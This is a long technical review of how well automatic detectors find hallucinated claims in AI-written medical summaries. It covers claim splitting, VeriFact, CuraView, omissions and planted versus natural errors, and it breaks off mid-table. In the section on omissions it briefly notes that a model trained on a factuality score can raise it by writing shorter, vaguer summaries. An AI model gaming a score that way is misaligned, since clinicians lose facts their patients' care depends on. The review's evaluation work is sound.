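A detector that wrongly flags 2% of correct claims would flag nearly half of all correct 30-claim summaries. To keep that share below 5%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of correct claims.

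*Factored Verification* (2023) uses a model to estimate the probability that each claim in a summary is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole summary. A summary with thirty claims, each estimated at 0.98, scores only 0.55.

For missed errors, length has the opposite effect on the overall verdict. If the detector misses each real error with probability m, it misses all k errors in a summary with probability mᵏ. With m = 0.25, that is 25% for one error and 1.6% for three, so a long summary with many errors is easier to reject than one with a single error. But the chance of catching every error is (1 − m)ᵏ, which is 42% for three errors and 13% for seven.

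Seven errors may not be an extreme number. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and the average was 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these differences may be omissions, which checking the claims in the note can't find. But if a note had seven false claims, a detector with m = 0.25 would almost certainly flag the note and still miss one or two of them.

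False alarms can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct claims (f = 0.02) and misses 25% of errors (m = 0.25). In a 30-claim summary with one error, it flags at least one claim 86% of the time but flags the actual error only 75% of the time. In the remaining 11% of cases, it misses the error and flags only correct claims, yet a test that scores only the overall verdict would count that as a success.

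A detector's mistakes on different claims are not independent. If it misreads one hospital's drug charts, it may wrongly flag every dose in a summary. Suppose the detector flags 20% of correct claims in a tenth of summaries and none elsewhere. The average f is still 0.02, but only about 10% of correct 30-claim summaries get a false flag, instead of the 45% expected if mistakes were independent. Clustering therefore reduces the number of correct summaries flagged, but it can let more bad summaries through. A detector that misinterprets "then" will miss all of a summary's errors about order, so the chance of missing every error in a bad summary can be far above mᵏ. Claims also depend on one another, so a detector that gets the date of the kidney injury wrong may also misjudge the reason for stopping metformin.

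### From sentence pairs to whole documents

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models were inaccurate. Researchers had trained most of the models on pairs of single sentences, then gave them entire news articles. One attempt reached 52% accuracy on a yes-or-no decision, hardly better than guessing.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, illustrate the problem with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Given both texts whole, an entailment model put the probability that the document supports the summary at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then gave it every pair of sentences separately:

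| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest scores in each column, here 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gives the summary a score of 0.67. Without its last sentence, the summary would get 0.985.

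Averaging the sentence scores works for three sentences but hides a single error in a long text. If 29 sentences scored 0.98 and one scored 0.04, the average would be 0.95. Multiplying the scores, as *Factored Verification* does, would give 0.02, but it also gives a low score to a long summary with no errors. A developer has to accept the flaw in one of these methods or report each sentence's score separately.

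Laban and colleagues measured the effect of text size using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones caught, so guessing gives 50%. With a model trained on one general set of sentence pairs, the simpler version of their program scored 56.4% when it compared whole texts and 71.2% when it compared two-sentence blocks of the document with single summary sentences. With a second training set added, it scored 72.1% on whole texts and only 73.1% with the best split. Much of the low first score on whole texts apparently came from the training data rather than from length itself. The summaries were also short, usually three sentences or fewer.

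Laban and colleagues acknowledge that comparing sentences in pairs can fail when a summary sentence combines facts from two places, because no single source sentence supports it. The method would probably miss the kidney-injury error for a related reason. One sentence of the note matches "kidney injury" well, and no pair contains both the injury and the antibiotics.

Later models learned from more varied material. AlignScore trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, and MiniCheck trained on examples written by a large language model. One version of MiniCheck can read about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On Si and colleagues' 12 tests, AlignScore averages 75.6% and MiniCheck 80.7%. Hospitals can also use a general language model as the judge or split the summary into single claims first, which introduces its own errors.

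### When the source is long

Even a newer detector may not be able to read a whole record. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on 337 responses about stories, articles and government reports that averaged 17,500 tokens. A language model had planted errors in half of the responses. One detector could read only 8,000 tokens, so it missed part of the text in 95% of cases and had a recall of 0.06. The other could read 32,000 tokens and had a recall of 0.55.

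The recall of 0.06 is odd, because a checker that can't find the evidence for a claim should flag too many claims, not too few. Perhaps the detector passes anything that doesn't conflict with the text it receives. Truncation may also have removed part of the response, which comes last in the input. A detector that drops half of a record without warning can pass a bad summary. Even a detector that received the full input missed almost half of the planted errors.

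The effect appears even in documents of moderate length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues report that every detector they tested did worse, by 0.09 to 0.23 in F1, on sources of more than 5,000 characters. That is about 800 words, shorter than many discharge summaries. They also point out that tests with long sources are rare, partly because labeling them is laborious. *PHANTOM* (2025) is one such test for financial documents, but medicine seems to have no equivalent.

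Finding a single fact in a long record is apparently much easier. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. From the shortest quarter of records to the longest quarter, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%, and Qwen3-30B's from 96.3% to 94.7%. Llama-Poro-2-70B, which couldn't read the longest records in full, fell from 92.6% to 6.2%. These models were answering questions rather than detecting errors, and the longer records belonged to different patients with different questions. Still, the first two models' small declines suggest that length alone doesn't make checking one fact much harder, provided the model can read the entire record.

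Scattered evidence is probably a bigger obstacle. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six automatic scorers on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, a program retrieved the most similar source sentences, and the scorer rated how well they supported it. Experts wrote the story summaries, so most of their sentences should be right, but one scorer, MiniCheck, gave them an average of only 0.11 out of 1 when given just the retrieved sentences. Adding the two sentences on each side of every retrieved sentence raised the average to 0.19. On the court judgments, the same change raised it from 0.47 to 0.60.

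Mujahid and colleagues also looked at broad claims, which resemble many parts of the source and condense a lot of it. In a medical summary, "her kidney function worsened during the stay" would be a broad claim, since it condenses a week of test results. Broad claims received lower scores in the fiction and legal sets, but often received higher ones in the computer science set, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the low scores were mistakes.

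### When the summary is long

The most detailed comparison by length of the checked text comes from Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*. They work for Quotient AI, which makes one of the seven detectors they tested. The table gives simple averages of the accuracies they report for four of the detectors on each type of text:

| Detector | How it reads the text | Sentence pairs (about 11 tokens) | Answers (about 32) | Summaries (about 174) |
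|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | One sentence at a time | 90.4% | 77.5% | 69.5% |
| Quotient Detections | One sentence at a time | 87.3% | 82.3% | 72.4% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | Whole | 70.4% | 88.8% | 83.9% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1 | Whole | 73.5% | 73.2% | 82.5% |

The two detectors that read sentence by sentence get worse as the text gets longer. Much of the decline comes from false flags, because both detectors flag an entire summary if they flag any sentence in it. They caught nearly all the false summaries, but MiniCheck's accuracy on summaries of medical papers from PubMed was 58%. If half of those summaries were false, MiniCheck must have flagged more than 80% of the correct ones. A false-alarm rate of 20% per sentence would be enough to cause that in an eight-sentence summary. Emery and colleagues suspect that sentences read in isolation lose the references that connect them,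 such as "then" and "this" in the five-sentence summary.

The other two detectors did better on summaries than on sentence pairs. On the medical material, six of the seven detectors scored higher on PubMed summaries than on short answers from PubMedQA. Vectara's accuracy was 89% on the summaries and 67% on the short answers, and Vertex AI's was 80% and 54%. Only Patronus Lynx did worse on the summaries, with 91% compared to 93% on the short answers.

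HalluMix seems to provide the only published medical comparison of its kind, and its results go against the idea that longer texts are harder to check. But its false summaries are real summaries attached to the wrong document. Detecting that a summary about asthma doesn't match a paper about hip fractures is much easier than finding one altered word.

The best evidence on detecting a small error in a long text comes from a study of novels. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) used book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and expert summaries averaging 505. They had GPT-4o alter about half of the summaries, either by rewriting one sentence to contradict the original or by adding a sentence of invented information. When GPT-4o-mini was asked whether a summary contained a hallucination, its balanced accuracy was 57%. A system that used the same model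 to extract and check separate claims scored 54%.

These results are close to chance, although the altered sentences were meant to "utterly" contradict the originals. A detector that Liu, Halder and colleagues trained for the task scored 67%, but this figure is doubtful because the precision and recall they report imply less than 60%. The models are also old, and a current one would probably do better.

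However, a trained detector can handle summaries almost as well as short answers when the errors are planted and obvious. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a small trained detector had an F1 of 0.97 on short answers and 0.96 on summaries from HaluEval, a general test with errors written by a language model. The reported accuracy implies that about three-quarters of the summaries were hallucinated, so flagging them all would have given an F1 of roughly 0.85. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, was 0.988 for summaries and 0.996 for answers.

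However, that comparison overstates how well the detector checks short answers against a source. Removing the source lowered F1 on answers by only 1%, which means the detector could recognise most false answers without it. F1 on summaries fell by 24%, so they were the better test of whether the detector used the source.

*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) finds that recent leading models are strong on question answering but considerably weaker on dialogue summaries. Si and colleagues' scores show a similar pattern. GPT-4o averages 71.4% on the four tests made from summaries and 78.5% on the other eight, while FaithLens averages 84.1% and 87.6%. The tests also differ in subject and in who labelled them, so length is only one possible reason for the gap.

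*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that measuring length often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods. If a test contains this pattern, a detector may score well on long texts by flagging anything long. Scores also depend on the unit being judged, as Belikova and Rykov point out, so the gap between two published scores can be attributed to length only if the unit is the same for both.

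Nobody seems to have published a controlled medical test that puts the same altered detail from the same record into a single extracted fact, a five-sentence summary and a full page. Lamarche and colleagues observe that many medical datasets contain only one kind of task, such as question answering or judging sentence pairs.

### When other sentences expose an error

A longer text can also help the checker. Suppose a summary says that the doctors stopped metformin because of kidney injury and, two sentences later, that the woman went home on her usual metformin. A reader would suspect a mistake without opening the record. The extracted fact "takes metformin" has no surrounding text that could contradict it.

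This helps only when the error conflicts with something else in the text. "Ceftriaxone for seven days" would not conflict with the rest of the five-sentence summary, and neither does the misplaced "then". Even when two sentences do conflict, that doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is. The doctors may well have restarted metformin before she went home, in which case both statements are true and the summary just left out a step.

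The experiments give this argument little support. Liu, Halder and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The average fell from 18.52 to 18.26 after GPT-4o inserted the errors, so the altered summaries read at least as smoothly as the originals. Perplexity may have missed some conflicts, because it measures fluency rather than logic and one sentence barely affects the average of a 505-token summary. But if most errors had obviously conflicted with the surrounding text, GPT-4o-mini should have scored better than 57%.

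The HaluEval result with the source removed is similar. A detector that could find errors from contradictions within the summary should have lost less than 24%. The test isn't quite fair, because the detector was trained with sources and then tested without them.

### When a short fact is hard

A short fact is easy to check when the record mentions it once. Suppose instead that the woman's record contains these entries:

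| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| March | Clinic letter: metformin 500 mg twice a day |
| June | Family doctor raises the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day |
| October, admission | Metformin stopped |
| October, discharge | Restart at 500 mg twice a day if the next kidney test is normal |

A program extracts "metformin 500 mg twice a day". The March entry matches exactly, the discharge entry matches if the reader ignores its condition, and the other two entries conflict with it. Whether the fact is right depends on a date that the program left out. A summary sentence such as "her doctors planned to restart metformin at 500 mg once her kidneys recovered" would be longer but easier to check, because it makes clear which entry it refers to.

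*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) compares clinical notes with the tables in an electronic health record. A checker has to work out what period a statement covers, then look for supporting or missing evidence across several tables, and most of that work doesn't depend on the statement's length.

Short texts can be hard to check outside medicine too. The detector that scored 0.97 on HaluEval's answers and 0.96 on its summaries scored only 0.82 on dialogue, where the replies are short but leave much implicit. Some short claims also take more reading to check than a long summary does. One line in a ten-year-old letter could disprove "No history of stroke", so the checker has to read the whole record.

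## Splitting a summary into single claims

A checker can break a summary into single claims, look up evidence for each one and judge them separately. This turns one long check into many short ones, each much like checking an extracted fact. But a language model also does the splitting, and a mistake at that step can hide an error in the summary before checking starts.

### From one text to many claims

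The method usually has five steps:

1. Split. A language model rewrites the text as short statements that each assert one thing.
2. Restore the context. "She received it for five days" becomes "The patient received ceftriaxone for five days", so that the claim makes sense on its own. Many systems do this in the same request as the first step.
3. Find evidence. A search program picks out the parts of the source that are most relevant to the claim.
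4. Judge. A model compares the claim with that evidence and returns a verdict.
5. Combine. The program turns the verdicts into a score for the whole text, or into a list of claims for someone to review.

The approach became popular with FActScore (2023), which checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. Its score for one text is

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

and a model's score is the average over its texts. A biography with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 0.75. Every claim counts equally, so in a medical summary the wrong ward would cost as much as the wrong dose.

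Later systems, such as VeriScore and MedScore, applied the method to texts other than biographies. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a program that also corrects answers. It splits a draft answer into facts, checks each against seven newly retrieved passages, and rewrites those it judges false. It repeats the checking and rewriting up to three times, then rebuilds the answer. A failed search does more harm here, because the program may rewrite a true claim instead of just flagging it.

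### Two ways to split the invented summary

The invented summary of the pneumonia patient ends: "She then developed kidney injury, so they stopped her metformin." The word "then" is wrong because she already had the kidney injury when she arrived. Here are two ways to split that sentence:

| Split | Claim | Does the note support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | The patient developed kidney injury after she received the antibiotics. | No |
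| Careful | Her doctors stopped her metformin. | Yes |
| Careful | They stopped it because of the kidney injury. | Yes |
| Careless | The patient developed kidney injury. | Yes |
| Careless | Her doctors stopped her metformin. | Yes |
| Careless | They stopped it because of the kidney injury. | Yes |

The rest of the summary yields about seven more claims, all of which match the note. The summary scores 9 out of 10 with the careful split and 10 out of 10 with the careless one, because the careless split drops the condition "after she received the antibiotics" and the error with it. Even a perfect judge could not find the error by checking those claims.

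Careless splits are easy to make. The word "then" means nothing in a sentence that stands alone, so the splitter has to replace it with the event it refers to or drop it, and dropping it is simpler. Losing a condition can also make a correct statement look wrong, as in MedScore's list of faulty claims.

Splitting generally works poorly for claims about order and cause. "They stopped metformin because of the kidney injury" contains two events and a link between them. A splitter that produces the smallest possible units would return "they stopped metformin" and "she had kidney injury", and nobody would check whether the injury was the reason for stopping.

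### How VeriFact checks a hospital summary

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, NEJM AI, December 2025) tested the method at Stanford University on the records of 100 patients. The records come from MIMIC-III, a de-identified collection from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two versions of the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay. A doctor wrote one at the time, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other from the notes of that admission. The median length was 164 words for the AI versions and 334 for the doctors' versions.

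In the version described in the preprint, the same Llama model also does most of the checking:

1. It splits the summary into claims. For comparison, Chung and colleagues also ran the whole test on ordinary sentences.
2. It splits all the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the results, called facts, in a searchable database. The doctor's discharge summary stays out, since it contains one of the texts under test.
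3. For each claim, a search by meaning and by shared words finds candidate facts. A second model ranks them, and up to 50 go to the judge, along with the type of note each came from and, in some versions, its date.
4. The judge picks one of three verdicts and gives a reason. "Supported" means that the facts fully support the claim. "Not Supported" means that they contradict it or support only part of it. "Not Addressed" means that they don't mention it.
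5. VeriFact reports the percentage of claims with each verdict and summarises the reasons.

In one example, the AI wrote six sentences about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split them into 30 claims and marked 27 as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One of the rejected claims was that the man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact could catch this error about cause because the splitter had kept the reason in the claim.

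The other rejected claim was that the patient had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact's stated reason was that the retrieved facts didn't mention it, so by VeriFact's own definitions the verdict should have been "Not Addressed".

VeriFact lets its judge make clinical inferences, but AgenticSum does not. In one example in VeriFact's prompt, the judge accepts "severe cardiac disease" for a patient whose heart pumps out only 23% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Another example calls an A1c of 6.8% normal, although 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The verdict in that example is still reasonable, because the claim was that the patient's diabetes was poorly controlled.

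The preprint has 13,290 statements, and *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the dataset released to match the published study, has 13,070. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, using the same notes and the same three verdicts. The majority label became the reference. When all three chose different verdicts, which happened 478 times, two more clinicians reviewed the statement, and a third joined them if those two disagreed.

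The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that rate, one reader would need more than an hour to check an AI-written summary with 28 claims, the median. Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A doctor who knows the patient would check faster than these clinicians did, but a hospital can't save time with AI summaries if people have to check every claim by hand.

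### Does VeriFact beat a clinician?

The preprint's headline is that VeriFact agreed with the reference labels up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The figure for the published version is 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The preprint's figures look different when the same kind of text stands on both sides:

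| Text and unit | Two clinicians | VeriFact and the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The headline compares VeriFact's score on sentences with the clinicians' score on single claims. When both are scored on single claims, they are practically equal. VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, partly because the doctors had used notes from other wards and conversations that MIMIC-III doesn't contain.

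Even two numbers in the same row aren't directly comparable, because anyone who labels reasonably well will agree with the reference label more often than with a single colleague. When two clinicians disagree, either of them may have made a mistake. The reference label combines at least three opinions, which removes many individual mistakes.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose there are only two labels, each clinician is right on 93.9% of claims, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

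0.939² + 0.061² ≈ 0.885

That matches the observed 88.5%. The majority of three such clinicians would be right about 98.9% of the time, and a fourth clinician of the same ability would agree with that majority on about 93% of claims, so VeriFact's 88.8% would be worse than a typical clinician's result. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 90% for a typical clinician, so VeriFact's 92.7% would be slightly better.

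These are rough estimates because real clinicians share some mistakes and had three labels to choose from. The released dataset includes each clinician's labels, so researchers could make a fairer comparison by scoring each clinician against the consensus of their colleagues.

The 92.7% is also the best result from 72 combinations of settings, chosen using the same labels used to calculate the score. This probably matters little, since several other combinations scored above 92%.

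### Agreement on unsupported claims

An overall agreement rate says little about how well a detector finds errors when most claims are correct. Clinicians themselves agreed much less about the other verdicts. These figures are for single claims in the AI-written summaries:

| Claims that at least one clinician labelled | Agreement between two clinicians |
|---|---|
| Supported | 88.7% |
| Not Supported | 34.0% |
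| Not Addressed | 31.1% |

The low figures partly result from how the groups were formed. When three people label a claim and one disagrees with the other two, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. A group made up entirely of such claims would score 33%, so the 34.0% means that all three clinicians rarely chose "Not Supported" together. The reference label for most of the possible errors in these summaries therefore depends on a split vote.

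Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact recognises supported claims well but tends to label claims "Not Supported" where clinicians choose "Not Addressed". A hospital that only wants to know which claims to review might not mind this confusion. Merging the two labels raises VeriFact's agreement with clinicians to about 79% on the doctors' summaries, but only from 88.8% to 89.3% on the AI-written claims.

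Whether VeriFact finds the unsupported claims in AI-written text can be estimated from another of its scores, AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance. With two labels, the formula is

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2q(1 − q)

A is the agreement rate, and q is the share of claims labelled "supported", averaged over VeriFact and the clinicians. For the best version on single claims, A is 0.893 and AC1 is 0.88, so q is about 0.94.

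Out of 1,000 claims, then, the two sides rejected an average of about 57 each. They disagreed on 107 claims, each rejected by only one side, so disagreements account for nearly all the rejections. Even allowing for the rounding of AC1, both sides could have rejected at most about 27 of the same claims. The F1 for unsupported claims would then be at most about 0.34.

If VeriFact and the clinicians rejected claims about equally often, a program that approved every claim would have agreed with the clinicians on roughly 94% of them, more than VeriFact did, without catching any errors. Some of VeriFact's apparent mistakes may come from reference labels that were decided by split votes, but an agreement rate near 90% is not evidence that VeriFact finds most errors.

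Another detector had similar trouble on the same dataset. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) reports that the detector's flags for "Not Supported" claims had a precision of about 0.29 and a recall of about 0.18, apparently counting only high-confidence flags. The detector therefore missed more than four out of five of these claims. Its precision was still better than chance, since about 8% of claims had that label and random flags would have had a precision of about 0.08.

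### How much depends on the search

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's agreement more than any other setting. With the best search method and facts in date order, agreement on AI-written claims was 70.9% when the judge was given five facts and 88.8% when it was given 50. The judge was the same, so many of its rejections with five facts must have come from missing evidence. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed.

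The extra facts stopped VeriFact from rejecting many good claims, but apparently also made it accept some bad ones. By the same calculation as above, the weakest version, which saw five facts, agreed with the clinicians in rejecting between 35 and 48 of every 1,000 claims. For the best version, the figure was at most 27. With 50 facts to choose from, a judge can more easily find one that seems to fit.

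The order of the retrieved facts can also change VeriFact's verdict. One claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search returned seven facts, including one that he had taken the Ambien and two that attributed his mental state to an infection. VeriFact rejected the claim when the facts were sorted by relevance but accepted it when they were sorted by time, citing the note about the Ambien, which doesn't mention any effect on his mental state. On average, the order made little difference to agreement, but this claim is about a cause, and a fact about one of the two events can easily be mistaken for evidence that one caused the other.

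For many of these patients, a checker might not need to search the record. The median record has 25 notes, and a typical note has about 375 words, so the whole record is around 9,400 words. Many current models can read that much at once. Longer records would still need a search or a model that can read more at once.

### Errors in the splitting itself

VeriFact's agreement figures don't account for splitting errors, because the clinicians saw the claims one at a time, without the summary they came from. If the splitter had dropped the word "then" from the invented summary, the clinicians and VeriFact would both have marked "the patient developed kidney injury" as supported, and the test would have counted this as agreement.

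Chung and colleagues give a real example in which an AI summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and then three conditions for which the tests had found no evidence. The splitter paired every test with every condition. One of the resulting claims was that the echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye.

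Still, rewriting a text as claims has clear advantages over splitting it into sentences. In the doctors' summaries, 19.8% of the sentences couldn't be true or false, usually because they were fragments or too vague, and sometimes because they were instructions or questions. The same was true of 0.4% of the claims from those summaries.

The quality of the split depends on the model. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had language models split 2,168 clinical notes of four types from three hospital systems. This gave 987,266 pairs of texts for testing whether one supports the other. Clinicians reviewed some of the output. Google's Gemini produced highly relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact splits text with a later Llama model. Chung and colleagues checked whether VeriFact's claims were well formed, but this doesn't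 show whether any were missing.

A splitter that produces fewer claims can change a score even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a summary has nine correct details and one wrong one:

| Splitter | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each detail its own claim | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 90% |
| Combines the correct details into four claims | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 80% |
| Skips the wrong detail | 9 correct | 100% |

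Two hospitals with different splitters therefore can't compare their factuality scores, even if they use the same judge and the same kind of record.

### When splitting helps

VeriFact agreed with the reference more often on whole sentences than on single claims, 92.7% against 88.8%. The comparison is uneven because 50 retrieved sentences give the judge much more evidence than 50 retrieved claims, as a sentence contains about 2.2 times as much information as a claim. But the extra evidence explains only part of the gap, since agreement was still as high as 91.6% with 25 sentences, which hold about as much information as 55 claims.

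A sentence with four correct details and one wrong one has no obvious single label. Under VeriFact's rules it is "Not Supported", but readers may apply that rule differently, which could be why clinicians agreed less on sentences than on single claims. When checking whole sentences, VeriFact also never labeled AI-written text "Not Addressed" in the configuration Chung and colleagues examined in detail. A flag on one claim is more useful to a doctor who has to find the mistake than a flag on a sentence with several claims.

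Results outside medicine are also mixed. In SummaC, splitting greatly improved one entailment model but barely helped another with broader training. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on the altered summaries of novels when given separate claims instead of the whole text. In HalluMix, detectors that worked sentence by sentence lost accuracy on summaries.

Splitting seems to help most when the judge is weak at reading long texts. A judge that reads them well gains less and can miss the links between sentences once the summary is split. Splitting also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A sensible design might be to judge each claim separately, then have a model read the whole summary once for errors of order and cause. The studies here don't test that combination.

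### CuraView and the record as a graph

CuraView, the system that grades evidence from E1 (explicit support) to E4 (contradiction), checks whole sentences and tries to keep the links on the other side, in the evidence. Ye and colleagues build a knowledge graph for each patient, which stores the record as items and the relations between them. For the invented patient, part of it might look like this:

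metformin → stopped on → admission day
metformin → stopped because of → kidney injury
ceftriaxone → started on → admission day

A program that starts from "kidney injury" in the graph can follow links to metformin and its date, then compare that date with the start of the antibiotics. A search for similar passages could miss that connection.

This works only if the graph is good. Ye and colleagues first built it with general instructions and got 240 items per patient in seven disconnected pieces. Instructions written for medical records reduced this to 58 items in one connected graph, and the F1 for detecting errors rose by 43%. The smaller graph presumably left out duplicates and irrelevant details, and a program can't trace a connection between items in separate pieces.

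The test covered 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. A version of Qwen3-14B that Ye and colleagues had trained for the task caught 90.9% of the contradictions, with a precision of 76.5% and an F1 of 0.831. Before that training, the model's F1 was about 0.55. Two detectors modelled on earlier methods scored 0.639 and 0.631, but they probably differ from CuraView in other ways besides the graph, so we can't tell from the gap how much the graph contributes.

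These scores can't be compared with VeriFact's. CuraView was tested on errors that another part of the system was designed to generate, whereas VeriFact was tested on text Llama wrote without being told to include errors. Errors would probably be rarer in real summaries, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

CuraView gives each sentence one grade, and a single contradiction is enough for E4. To help the reader find the problem, it also names the type of error, such as a wrong drug, value or time, and it can name several for one sentence. The wrong-time type includes errors in the order of events, so the system at least checks for errors like the misplaced "then", although the sentence containing it doesn't mention the antibiotics.

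### Omissions

Claim-by-claim checking covers only what the summary says, so it can't detect what is missing. For example, this shorter summary of the invented note scores 100% because the note supports every claim: "A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes came to hospital with pneumonia and received ceftriaxone for five days." But it leaves out the kidney injury and the metformin, and a family doctor who relies on it might renew her metformin prescription.

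A model trained to raise this score can do so by writing shorter, vaguer summaries. Deleting a doubtful claim raises the score whether or not the patient's next doctor needed it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact doesn't address omissions. Their AI-written summaries had about half as many words as the doctors' versions, and the agreement figures don't measure whether they left out anything important.

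Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied medical summaries and found rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, as cited by Ye and colleagues. The two percentages may not be shares of the same total, since an omitted sentence isn't in the summary. In a Stanford trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, doctors reported some omissions and inaccuracies, but hallucinations were rare, according to Healthcare Purchasing News.

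To find omissions, a checker has to work in the other direction. It starts with a list of facts that the summary ought to contain and looks for each one:

coverage = key facts in the summary / all key facts

If the key facts for the invented patient are pneumonia, ceftriaxone, kidney injury and stopped metformin, the short summary covers two of the four. Coverage is much like recall, and the share of supported claims is much like precision.

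The difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians write down the key facts, and a "jury" of several language models checks whether a summary includes them. The jury agreed closely with a panel of physicians (kappa 0.81). But someone has to write a list for every patient, which is practical for testing a new system on a sample of cases and much less so for every discharge. A model could write the list instead, but it would have to choose a few important facts from hundreds, which is the same choice the summariser may have got wrong.

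The list can also contain facts that the summariser could not have known. *Demo* (2025) tests software that summarises records for tumour boards, where specialists plan cancer treatment. Its reference facts come from transcripts of those meetings, and only 75.1% of these facts had at least partial support in the available notes. For example, one patient's fatigue during chemotherapy came up at the meeting but was not in the exported record. The test excludes facts without support in the notes, which is fair to the software, but the specialists had thought them worth mentioning.

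## Planted errors and the errors models make by themselves

Many of the better detector scores above come from tests on planted errors. A language model wrote MedHallu's false answers on request, and one part of CuraView generated the mistakes that another part looked for. A hospital needs a detector for natural errors, the ones a model makes in ordinary use, and a good score on planted errors may not carry over to them.

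Belikova and Rykov sort test sets by where the errors come from. In a natural set, a model does its usual task, and people then mark its mistakes. In a synthetic set, someone writes or inserts the errors. In a semi-natural set, a model makes its own mistakes, but under conditions that provoke them, such as answering a question without its source text. Planted errors are easy to produce in any number and of any type, but they can carry traces of the method that produced them.

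### Removing facts from a conversation

A team at Amazon compared planted and natural errors directly. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, started from ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor–patient conversations with a SOAP note for each. They planted errors by changing the conversation and leaving the note alone:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet splits the note into single facts and picks some that don't overlap.
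2. It rewrites the transcript so that those facts never come up but the conversation still flows.
3. Medical scribes check the new transcript. Across 570 transcripts they had to correct only 428 lines.

In one example, the patient talks about knee pain in the original conversation. The edited conversation omits it but the note still mentions it, so "knee pain" is now an unsupported claim. Because the claim was true of the original conversation, its wording doesn't show that it is an error. The number of removed facts gives the number of planted errors.

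For the natural set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1 wrote notes from the conversations. Scribes labelled every statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error, and BN and colleagues counted the first three as errors. Counting inferences as errors is the strict position in the dispute over what a note may infer. BN and colleagues also varied the prompts to induce hallucinations, which makes the set less natural than its name suggests.

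### How the detectors did on each set

BN and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between a detector's score for a note and the number of errors in that note, rather than whether the detector flagged the right claims. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. They ignored the correlation's sign because some scores fall as errors increase.

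They tried 19 methods. Some were existing scorers, such as ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and FENICE, which splits a summary into claims and tests each by entailment. Others were new. "Fact alignment" extracts facts from both the note and the transcript, then looks for each of the note's facts in the transcript's list. These are some of the results:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors | Natural errors, high severity |
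|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
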